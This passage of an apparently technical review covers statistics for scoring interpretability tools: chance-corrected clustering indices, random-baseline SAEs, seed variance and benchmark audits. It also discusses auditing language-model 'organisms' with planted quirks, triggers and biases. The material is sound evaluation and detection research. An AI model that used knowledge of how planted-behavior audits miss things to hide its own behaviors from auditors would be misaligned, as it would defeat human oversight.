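In the last row, a fairly good answer looks worse than chance. A random partition of ten items has almost five groups on average, so two random partitions agree on most pairs because both put the two items in different groups. That baseline makes little sense for a planted model, where the researcher knows the key. Drawing the tool's answer from all partitions is also unrealistic, because most partitions of 400 components have roughly 90 small groups, and few tools would return anything like that.

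The two serious options are shuffling, which keeps the group sizes fixed, and fixing only the number of groups. Gates and Ahn recommend choosing according to what the clustering method fixes. In k-means, for instance, the user sets the number of groups but not their sizes. They ran k-means 400 times on 1,797 handwritten digits, and almost every run produced different group sizes. Ordinary ARI, which assumes shuffling, was consistently higher than the version that fixed only the number of groups, and the two ranked the best runs differently.

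They also applied hierarchical clustering to 35 studies of gene activity in cancerous and healthy tissue. In seven studies, the result was better than chance under shuffling but worse than chance with only the number of groups fixed. In three others, the opposite was true. Some of these disagreements occurred even though the ordinary ARI was above 0.4.

A constructed example shows how such a reversal can arise. A network has 100 neurons in four planted modules of 25, and a tool must divide them into four groups. It puts one module in its own group, 73 of the other neurons in a second, and the last two neurons in a group each. Its ordinary ARI is 0.33. If the chance baseline is instead a division drawn at random from all divisions into four groups, its score is 0.01, because most such divisions are nearly even and separate more pairs of neurons than the tool's does.

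The tool did find a module, however, so 0.33 seems fairer than 0.01. Random answers with the same lopsided group sizes would average −0.47 on the scale that fixes only the number of groups, so 0.01 mixes a penalty for the sizes with credit for the membership. Shuffling is a better default for testing whether a tool put the right components together, because the score on the other scale also depends on whether the tool chose sensible sizes. The choice matters less when the groups are less lopsided. For the hypothetical clustering of 46 tasks that merged physical with social reasoning, the score would fall only from 0.78 to 0.75.

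For mutual information, when only the number of groups is fixed and both partitions are random, Gates and Ahn divide by the largest entropy that k groups could have. A perfect answer to an uneven key then scores below 1. With the earlier key of 490, 490 and 20 inputs, a perfect answer would score about 0.71.

### Two requirements for a score

Gösgens and colleagues formalize the idea of a fair zero as a requirement called the constant baseline. It applies to any key with more than one group and fewer groups than items. If random answers are generated by any rule that makes all answers with the same group sizes equally likely, their average score must be the same constant, whatever the key and the group sizes. ARI and AMI meet this requirement, but NMI does not, whether it is normalized by the arithmetic mean or the maximum. The version of ARI that fixes only the number of groups also fails,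 as the −0.47 above shows.

They argue that a researcher can ignore this requirement only when all the group sizes are known in advance, and that knowing the number of groups isn't enough. Setting the number of clusters from the key, as Rai and colleagues did, therefore doesn't make an unadjusted score safe.

Their other main requirement is monotonicity, which means that a score must rise whenever an answer changes and every pair it already had right stays right. Any such change involves splitting found groups without separating members of the same planted group, merging found groups that lie inside one planted group, or both. ARI, AMI and NMI with the arithmetic mean meet this requirement. NMI with the maximum does not, so it can give a strictly worse answer a higher score.

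This result is compatible with Gagolewski's finding that ARI and NMI sometimes fell after a misplaced item moved to its correct group, though the two appear to conflict. If several members of a module are misplaced together, moving only one of them separates it from the others and breaks pairs that were right. Gösgens and colleagues don't count that move as an improvement, whereas a researcher checking one component at a time probably would.

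They prefer two little-used scores to ARI. One is the ordinary correlation coefficient between two yes-or-no lists, which record for every pair whether the key puts it together and whether the tool does. In the notation used for ARI, it is

CC = (TN − PQ) / √(P(N − P) · Q(N − Q)).

It averages 0 under shuffling and equals ARI when P and Q are equal. It scores fine divisions higher than ARI does, giving the 40 pure groups of ten 0.26 instead of 0.13, but 0.26 is still below the noisy tool's 0.36.

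### Biases that depend on the key

Without a correction for chance, a score can be biased toward answers with more groups or toward answers with fewer, depending on the key. Lei, Bezdek and colleagues (2016), in *Ground Truth Bias in External Cluster Validity Indices*, compared random answers containing 2 to 15 groups with a random key of five groups. The Rand index rose with the number of groups in the answer. When they put 80% of the items in one group of the key, the index fell as the number of groups in the answer rose.

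The formula for the expected Rand index explains the reversal. If a random answer has c equal groups and there are many items, then p is 1/c and

E[RI] = (1 − s) + (2s − 1)/c.

Randomly dividing inputs into more groups raises the expected Rand index when s, the share of input pairs that belong to the same planted group, is below one half, and lowers it when s is above one half. With four equal mechanisms, moving from two random groups to ten raises the expected index from 0.50 to 0.70. With 20 triggered inputs among 1,000, the same change lowers it from 0.50 to 0.13. A researcher who used the Rand index on both models would therefore favor fine divisions on the first and coarse divisions on the second, even if all the groupings were random.

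Of the 26 pair-counting scores that Lei and colleagues tested, five had this reversal: the Rand index and four functions of it. ARI did not have it when the answers were completely random, but did when every answer had one correct group, containing 20% of the items, and the rest were divided at random. ARI was then higher for answers with more groups under one key, and for answers with fewer groups under another key, whose second group was much larger. By the formula, going from two groups to 15 would raise ARI from about 0.21 to 0.27 with the first key and lower it from about 0.28 to 0.23 with the second.

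This setup is artificial, but a tool could plausibly find one mechanism clearly and scatter everything else. The correction for chance sets the score of a completely random answer, but two tools with the same real success can still score differently if one divides more at random than the other.

The correction also doesn't remove the bias that Klede and colleagues describe in AMI when several answers are scored against one fixed key. In the 400-component example, this bias favors answers with more groups. AMI has a standard deviation of about 0.004 for random groups of 100 and 0.009 for random pairs, so a set of pairs will usually have the highest score among many random answers. An advantage of less than 0.01 is negligible in a test of this size. Standardized mutual information removes the bias, but Gösgens and colleagues show that it isn't monotone and has no fixed maximum, so it is better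 suited to testing whether an answer beats chance than to grading how good the answer is.

### Shuffled labels and the structure of a network

All these null models wrongly treat the components of a real network as interchangeable. Text about mathematics contains different words from text about cooking, and neurons that respond to similar words tend to fire together even if training has given them no shared function. A tool can therefore score better than shuffled labels by picking up structure in the inputs. In the earlier study by Adam and colleagues, the loss kernel recovered image labels perfectly from an untrained network, which would have counted as a complete success when compared with shuffled labels.

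In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) used AMI to compare two groupings of the roughly 16,000 latents in an SAE trained on one layer of the language model Gemma 2 2B. One grouping was based on which latents fired in the same 256-token blocks of text, and the other on how similar their directions were. There was no planted key, so AMI measured only whether the two groupings agreed. AMI was 954 standard deviations higher than when they shuffled the direction-based labels.

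The number of standard deviations above chance mostly reflects how many latents there were. With 16,000 latents, scores from shuffled groupings vary very little around their average. If both groupings had two equal groups, an AMI of about 0.06 would be 954 standard deviations above chance. The result rules out coincidence, but it doesn't show that the agreement is strong.

In a separate test, Li and colleagues trained a classifier to predict a latent's firing-based group from its direction, then repeated this with random directions. The classifier did better with the real directions by 74 standard deviations. But an SAE latent fires when the activations point in a certain way, so latents with similar directions may fire on similar text for that reason alone. Replacing the directions after training breaks this link as well as any other relation between direction and firing. A stricter comparison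 would be to train an SAE whose directions were random from the start, let it learn when each latent should fire, and measure the same agreement.

### Random parts as a baseline

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built baselines of this kind. They first tested whether good reconstruction shows that an SAE has found planted features. They placed 3,200 features in random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each sample a sum of about 20 of them. The SAEs had matching settings, with 3,200 latents and about 20 active per sample.

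When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance in the samples but recovered almost no features. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. A TopK SAE, which fixes the number of active latents in each sample, recovered 99.9% of the features. The researchers suggest that this limit allows fewer alternative solutions.

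In a second version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four SAEs then explained about 71% of the variance, so a researcher could not have told them apart by reconstruction. But TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

They also tested the four architectures on *SynthSAEBench*. With 20 active latents, the average similarity between planted features and their closest latents was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka, the lowest of the four. *SynthSAEBench* had ranked Matryoshka first, but it did not test TopK, and it added a training term to Matryoshka that may explain the better result.

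Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on real language models, where the true features are unknown, and held parts of each SAE at or near random values. The frozen-decoder version fixes each latent's direction at random and learns only when to use it. The frozen-encoder version fixes the random pattern that each latent responds to and learns the directions. The soft-frozen-decoder version lets each direction move but keeps its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or more.

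The table gives their results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three runs. Probing accuracy measures how well the single best latent detects a concept such as positive sentiment, and guessing would score 0.50. Causal editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing the others.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Causal editing |
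|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Automated interpretability scores for the latents also hardly differed, at 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. The baseline matters in the probing column, where the trained SAE is 22 percentage points above guessing but only three above an SAE with random directions. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, one will often track a concept by luck.

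The researchers' conclusion that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong. Across two models and several layers and architectures, the trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, higher probing accuracy in 21, and higher causal editing scores in 20. The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. The researchers calculate that it has almost no chance of matching an arbitrary feature exactly, but each latent only has to keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction, so it can turn by up to 37 degrees. A latent that starts at right angles to a feature could therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 to it. The results with a limit of 0.95, which would allow a similarity of only about 0.3, support their argument better. Explained variance fell to 0.69, but probing accuracy was still 0.64 and causal editing 0.68.

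A small gap can also mean that the test can't distinguish good from bad. On a later layer of Gemma and on Llama 3 8B, every SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.53 on causal editing, whether or not it had been trained.

The researchers recommend training all three baselines on the same data as any new SAE, scoring them on the same measures, repeating the runs, and reading the gap between the SAE and the baselines separately for each measure. The same approach would work with planted features, where even random directions have some similarity to the planted ones. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the closest to a given planted feature has an average cosine similarity of about 0.35. With the 73,728 latents and 2,304 dimensions of the Gemma experiment, that average is about 0.09. An average similarity of 0.4 would be close to chance in the first setting and far above it in the second.

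For model organisms, the natural baseline is the same model without the planted behavior. If a tool's groups match the key equally well before and after fine-tuning, the match doesn't come from the planted mechanism.

### Chance levels in genomic models

Biologists also test interpretability tools against known answers. Proteins called transcription factors bind to DNA at short characteristic sequences called motifs. Researchers train a model to predict whether a stretch of DNA contains a binding site, then use an attribution method to score how much each position contributed to the prediction. If the highest-scoring stretch overlaps the known motif, the method appears to have found what the model uses. The motif serves as the answer key, although nobody planted it in the model.

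Han and Kim (2026), in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, calculated how much overlap a random stretch would have. For a motif of length L in a window of length N, the expected share of the motif it covers is

L / (N − L + 1).

In windows of 512 positions, the chance level ranged from 0.0118 to 0.0427 across 268 factors, a 3.6-fold difference due entirely to motif length. The motifs also tend to lie near the middle of the window, so Han and Kim calculated a second, higher chance level from the motifs' actual positions. They then rescaled recovery in the same way as ARI.

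They applied this to five transcription factors. Zhou, Huang and Li had classed CTCF and MAX as positive controls, GATA1 as a case where the method recovered the motif less well because the motif is short, and SP1 and TBP as near-complete failures.

| Factor | Original class | Raw recovery | Chance level | Corrected recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | Positive control | 0.586 | 0.070 | 0.555 |
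| GATA1 | Partial failure | 0.502 | 0.044 | 0.479 |
| MAX | Positive control | 0.339 | 0.036 | 0.314 |
| TBP | Failure | 0.013 | 0.053 | −0.042 |
| SP1 | Failure | 0.009 | 0.048 | −0.041 |

Han and Kim conclude that correcting for chance leaves two classes instead of three, because GATA1 is recovered better than one of the positive controls. The second part is true, but the correction has little to do with it. GATA1 already ranks second in the raw column. (The paper contradicts itself on whether these raw values come from its own models or from the earlier study's published figure. The same values appear in a table of its own measurements, and repeated training runs gave similar ones, so its own models are the likelier source.)

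Han and Kim also divided the earlier study's values by the chance levels. Recovery was 15.3 times chance for CTCF, 15.4 for MAX and 13.3 for GATA1. These ratios are similar, but they imply raw recoveries of about 0.59, 0.31 and 0.29. Subtracting chance and rescaling gives 0.57, 0.29 and 0.28, so CTCF's recovery is still about twice that of the other two. The choice between dividing by chance and subtracting it can therefore matter more than the chance level itself. Correcting for chance is most useful for SP1 and TBP, where it shows that a recovery of about 1% is no better than would be expected from a random stretch.

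Tests that delete parts of the input also need a baseline, because they depend on the model no longer predicting a binding site when no evidence is left. The model for CTCF gave a completely masked sequence a score of 0.596, above the threshold for predicting a site, so a deletion test on that model could show little effect.

Recovery can be at chance even when the attribution method works. The TBP model gave random DNA sequences an average score of 0.983, higher than the 0.745 it gave real binding sites, and the SP1 model also scored random sequences slightly higher. Neither model seems to need the motif to make its prediction, so an accurate attribution method wouldn't be expected to highlight it.

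## Whether a difference in score reflects a difference between methods

One tool may score a few points higher than another because of the tools' random seeds, the threshold at which a planted feature counts as found, the choice of test items or the planted model, even if it is not the better tool. Correcting for chance can show that a tool found something, but it doesn't establish that the tool did better than the other. Repeating the test with new seeds shows how much the seeds matter, though the result still might not hold on another model.

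### Seeds and thresholds

Training an SAE involves random choices, such as its starting weights, so retraining it with a new seed produces different latents. In *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, Tajfar and Tajfar (2026) measured how much this affects the recovery of planted features. They placed 384 features in random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each sample from three of them. They trained an SAE with 1,024 latents three times, changing only the seed, and computed the feature recovery rate at several similarity thresholds.

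| Run | Recovered at 0.8 | Recovered at 0.9 | Recovered at 0.927 | Area under the recovery curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.7% | 64.1% | 25.0% | 0.9017 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 68.8% | 33.1% | 0.9067 |
| 3 | 97.4% | 64.3% | 21.9% | 0.9013 |

The threshold of 0.927 comes from a formula in earlier work, and here it is high enough that no latent can match two features at once. At that threshold, 55% of the features were recovered by some of the three runs but not all. Yet the area under the recovery curve differed by at most 0.0054 between runs.

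The recovery curve plots the share of features recovered against the threshold. A feature whose closest latent has a similarity of 0.9 counts as recovered at every threshold up to 0.9, so the area under the curve is simply the average of these similarities:

∫₀¹ FRR(t) dt = (1/n) Σ c_i,

where FRR(t) is the feature recovery rate at threshold t, n is the number of features and c_i is the similarity between feature i and its closest latent.

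The average stays steady partly because gains and losses cancel. Run 2 recovered 91 features that run 1 had missed and missed 60 that run 1 had recovered, so 151 features changed status but the total rose by only 31. Averaging over many features also reduces random variation. If each feature's similarity varied independently between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, the average would have a standard deviation of only 0.0026. Near the threshold, a drop in similarity from 0.93 to 0.92 turns a recovered feature into a missed one but lowers the average by less than 0.0001.

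If each run had recovered a random set of features at the rates in the table, 59% would have changed status. The actual figure, 55%, is not much lower, so at this threshold, whether an SAE recovers a particular feature depends mostly on the training run. The experiment may exaggerate the problem, because all the planted features were equally common and none was much easier to learn than the rest, whereas features in a language model differ greatly in how often they occur.

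The choice of threshold matters just as much. At a threshold of 0.8, every run recovered at least 97% of the features, so no more than 7% could have changed status. Halfway through training, a different run came first at each of the three thresholds, although all three runs used the same method. Someone comparing two methods with one run each could easily mistake a difference like this for a difference between the methods.

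Tajfar and Tajfar also prove a condition under which a recovered feature must stay recovered after retraining. The feature's similarity has to exceed the threshold by at least the distance between its closest latent and the nearest latent in the new SAE. No feature that met the condition was lost in their tests, but no feature met it across seeds. Checking the condition also requires the new SAE, so a researcher still has to retrain to find out whether a claim survives.

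### Testing the benchmarks on planted features

SAE researchers usually compare architectures on language models, where nobody knows the true features, so they rely on substitutes such as SAEBench, a standard set of tests. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audits these tests, partly by checking whether their scores track the ground truth when it has been planted.

For that check, the audit trained 35 SAEs on *SynthSAEBench*, using five architectures at seven levels of sparsity, and built synthetic versions of three tests:

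- Sparse probing trains a classifier to detect a concept from only the k most informative latents.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that confuses two concepts, such as profession and gender. It switches off the N latents most associated with the unwanted concept and measures how much of the confusion disappears.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) switches off the N latents that matter most to one classifier and measures how much more this damages that classifier than related ones.

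The table shows the rank correlation between each test's score and MCC across the 35 SAEs. The sparse probing tasks here involve combinations of planted features.

| Test | Few latents | More latents | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (k = 1, 4, 16) | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| SCR (N = 10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP (N = 10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

Sparse probing tracked the planted truth most closely, but its scores saturate. When the probe used 16 latents to detect a single feature, almost every SAE scored above 0.99, even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

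SCR's correlation of 0.65 at its usual setting of ten latents looks reasonable, but SCR ranked the audit's oracle, an SAE whose latents matched 4,096 planted features perfectly, below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. At 500 latents, better SAEs tended to score worse.

TPP had no relationship with MCC at its usual setting. Its correlation of 0.60 at 500 latents isn't reassuring, because TPP correlated even more strongly with MCC (0.71) on rarer features that the audit assumed the SAEs had not learned.

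The audit also reports that SCR's correlation ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 when the synthetic data changed, and presents this as a sign of fragility. But each alternative dataset had only five trained SAEs, too few to measure a correlation well.

Two of the tests in SAEBench need real text or a real language model, so the audit checked them differently. It made two damaged versions of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, one with the latents' directions shuffled and one with random weights, and ran six tests on these and the original. The six included sae-probes, a newer form of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. They also included autointerp, which measures whether a written description of a latent predicts when it fires, and RAVEL, which measures whether changing latents can edit one fact without disturbing others.

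| Test | Original SAE | Shuffled directions | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Autointerp | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The first three tests could not detect the shuffling, because they depend only on when latents fire and ignore their directions. They are therefore no help in choosing an SAE for steering. The random SAE's 0.745 on sae-probes could also pass for a weak but real result if nobody had run the control, as Korznikov and colleagues found with their partly random SAEs. (The audit counts TPP as passing both checks, but the original SAE's score varied by 0.029 between only three reruns, so a drop from 0.046 is weak evidence.)

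### Rerunning the test and retraining the tool

Even on an unchanged SAE, a test's score shifts when the test itself runs with a new seed. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* ran each test five times on one SAE and calculated the smallest gap between two single scores that would be significant at the 95% level:

smallest reliable gap = t · √2 · s ≈ 3.93 s,

where s is the standard deviation over the five runs and t is 2.78, the usual multiplier for a sample of five. For classifiers that use one latent, the gap is 0.004 on sae-probes and 0.035 on the original sparse probing. Averaging over more datasets probably accounts for much of the improvement, although sae-probes also fits its classifiers more carefully. Averaging several runs of each SAE lowers the multiplier, to about 2.3 for three runs and 1.5 for five. (The audit gives 1.6 and 1.0, which don't follow from its own formula.)

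A gap larger than this shows that two particular SAEs differ on the test, but not that one architecture is better, because retraining either SAE would give another score. To measure the effect of retraining, the audit trained four closely related Matryoshka SAEs three times each and scored them at several points during training. With one latent, the choice of variant accounted for 27% of the variance in sae-probes scores and the training seed for 8%. On the original sparse probing test, the variant accounted for 5% and the seed for 71%, so if a researcher trained each variant only once, differences in score on that test would mostly reflect the seeds.

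On nine of 34 scores, a different variant won under each of the three seeds. Random winners would produce this pattern on about 13 scores, so the variance shares are better evidence. They may understate how well the scores detect larger differences, because the four variants were very similar. In another comparison, sae-probes separated BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs well throughout training.

### Using agreement between runs in place of the truth

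In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) test SAEs without planted features. They train the same SAE at least twice and compute the MCC between two runs, using the second SAE's features as the reference.

Song and colleagues first tested agreement between runs on synthetic data with 16 planted features in eight dimensions. During training, agreement rose and fell with the match to the planted features, and the two ended at similar values. On Pythia-160M, TopK SAEs reached an average agreement of about 0.80, which is close to a best case because each architecture's settings were chosen to maximize agreement. Agreement was 0.96 for the most active latents but only 0.51 for the least active, which makes a single SAE less reliable for finding a rare backdoor.

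Two runs can disagree with each other even when both match the planted features well. With 160 latents for 80 planted features, the SAEs matched the truth at an average of 0.95 but one another at only 0.77. Several latents can be reasonable matches for the same feature, so different runs end up with different ones. The match to the truth is also averaged over only the best 80 latents, while the agreement between runs is averaged over all 160.

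More seriously, runs can agree and both be wrong. In a constructed example, an SAE has a single latent for two planted features that lie at right angles and nearly always fire together at equal strength. The best direction for reconstruction is about halfway between them. Every run will learn that direction, so agreement between runs is close to 1, but the latent's similarity to either feature is only about 0.71. Runs with different seeds share the same data and training objective, so any error caused by either will appear in every run. The merged latents in *Sparse but Wrong*, which came from allowing too few active latents, are an error of this kind.

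Song and colleagues describe agreement as a practical lower bound on the match to the truth. This held in their synthetic experiments but fails in the example above. It would also fail for principal component analysis, which always returns the same directions for the same data, whether or not they are the right ones. The researchers warn that consistency does not replace checking whether an explanation is faithful to the model. Low agreement is a good reason to distrust a claim about an individual latent, but high agreement shows only that the result is not due to the seed.

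### The choice of model organism

For tools that search for planted behaviors, the choice of organism can affect the score more than any of the factors above. Six of the seven training methods that Szablewski and colleagues used fine-tune a finished model on example conversations, documents that describe the quirk, or pairs of answers with one marked as better, each with and without unrelated data mixed in. The seventh adds the quirk to the model's original preference training, which is closer to how a real model might develop an unwanted behavior.

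The researchers matched organisms with the same quirk on how often they showed it, usually to within six percentage points, so differences in tool success can't simply mean that some organisms show the quirk more. The organisms from the seventh training method were usually among the hardest for two of the tools, activation oracles and steering. Otherwise, the ranking of training methods by difficulty varied with the quirk, the tool and the base model. Mixing in unrelated data, which earlier work had recommended to make organisms more realistic, made the quirk harder for activation oracles to find in two of eight comparisons, easier in two and about the same in four.

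Szablewski and colleagues then made 96 more organisms by training a fresh model of a different architecture to imitate an existing organism's answers. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained organisms and 16.3% of the time in the imitators, although both groups again showed the quirk at similar rates. The same tool's score would therefore depend heavily on which kind of organism a benchmark used.

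Retraining with the data in a different order, by contrast, barely changed the scores. An error bar based on reruns of one recipe would therefore miss most of the variation. The researchers had the resources to test this on only one quirk, a set of false beliefs about baking cakes. The tools scored poorly on that quirk, which left less room for the scores to vary.

All of this can affect a comparison between tools because an organism can be hard for some tools and not for others. Among the organisms that prefer Italian food, the seventh method produced a model that was hard for activation oracles and steering but not for the logit lens. Wang and colleagues found a clearer case in 163 organisms with planted medical biases. SAEs, steering toward honesty and the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens, all helped a language-model auditor find a bias about race. On a bias about age, however,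 steering lowered the auditor's average score by 0.21 on a five-point scale.

### Damage from planting a behavior

Some of this variation may come from damage that training does to the model. Besides confirming that the behavior appears only with its trigger, Wang and colleagues propose four checks against the original model: whether general knowledge is preserved, whether ordinary conversation is as good, whether a judge can tell the two models' written reasoning apart, and whether the change in activations on unrelated text reveals the planted behavior.

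By their count, all 11 earlier studies they reviewed reported how often the planted behavior appeared. Only four fully reported general knowledge, one reported the naturalness of the reasoning, and one reported the naturalness of the activations. None fully reported conversation quality.

These omissions can bias a comparison. When Wang and colleagues examined 80 organisms from Pando, conversation quality was 86% of the original model's, and the naturalness of written reasoning was 47%. In one example, an organism trained to answer yes or no gave no explanation when asked for one. A tool compared with simply asking the model looks better than it should if the organism has lost the ability to answer.

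The checks are useful for excluding badly damaged organisms, but they can't predict how a tool will do on the rest. Among the medical organisms, the Jacobian lens revealed more in those with the race bias if they had kept more medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49), and less in those with the gender bias if they had kept more conversational ability (−0.40). All these links are correlations, and adjusting for them would not replace testing on several organisms.

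### A comparison over organisms

A fair comparison has to treat both the organisms and the items within each one as samples. In a hypothetical example, two tools each answer 100 questions about each of eight organisms.

| Organism | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A, % correct | 90 | 85 | 75 | 70 | 50 | 45 | 39 | 26 | 60 |
| Tool B, % correct | 60 | 60 | 55 | 60 | 50 | 50 | 45 | 36 | 52 |
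| Difference | 30 | 25 | 20 | 10 | 0 | −5 | −6 | −10 | 8 |

Pooling the 800 answers from each tool gives a 95% interval of 3 to 13 points for Tool A's lead, which looks conclusive. But that interval applies only to these eight organisms. To estimate how the tools would compare on others like them, the calculation has to use the spread of the eight differences:

average difference ± t · s/√m,

where m is the number of organisms, s is the standard deviation of the differences (15.5 points) and t is 2.36 for eight organisms. The interval becomes −5 to 21 points, so Tool B might well be the better tool. Asking 1,000 questions about each organism would only reduce the margin from 13 points to about 12. With the same average and spread, it would take 17 organisms for the interval to exclude zero.

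Pairing greatly reduces the margin of error because some organisms are harder for both tools. If each tool had been tested on its own eight organisms, with the same spread of scores, the margin would have been about 20 points. When the tools need training, as SAEs do, each should be trained with several seeds per organism and its scores averaged across seeds before taking the difference.

The formula also assumes that the organisms are independent. If the first four shared one quirk and the last four another, the example would contain only two quirks, and the natural conclusion would be that Tool A is better at finding the first quirk. The 61 organisms of Szablewski and colleagues cover three quirks and two base models, so they are much weaker evidence about quirks in general than 61 independent organisms would be.

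Within one organism, an interval for ARI should come from resampling the items, not the pairs, because each item belongs to many pairs. Drawing the items without replacement is safer, because an item drawn twice would form a pair with its own copy. The tool and the key always put the two copies in the same group, which inflates the score when groups are small.

Researchers should choose their scores and thresholds before they see any results. They should pick one main score that suits the method's purpose and a few others to show how much the result depends on that choice. If two equally good methods are compared on five independent scores, each tested at the 5% level, at least one score will show a significant difference 23% of the time. Scores computed from the same contingency table are related, so the true figure would be lower, but choosing among them after seeing the results still favors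 the method the researcher hopes will win.

Every comparison should also include a random tool and an oracle, run through the same steps. If the oracle scores below real tools, as it did on SCR, the score is unfit for ranking them. The random tool helps show whether a lead is large enough to matter. On sae-probes with five latents, a gap of 0.008 between two SAEs can be statistically reliable, but it is only about 6% of the gap between the random SAE and the trained one in the audit's controls.
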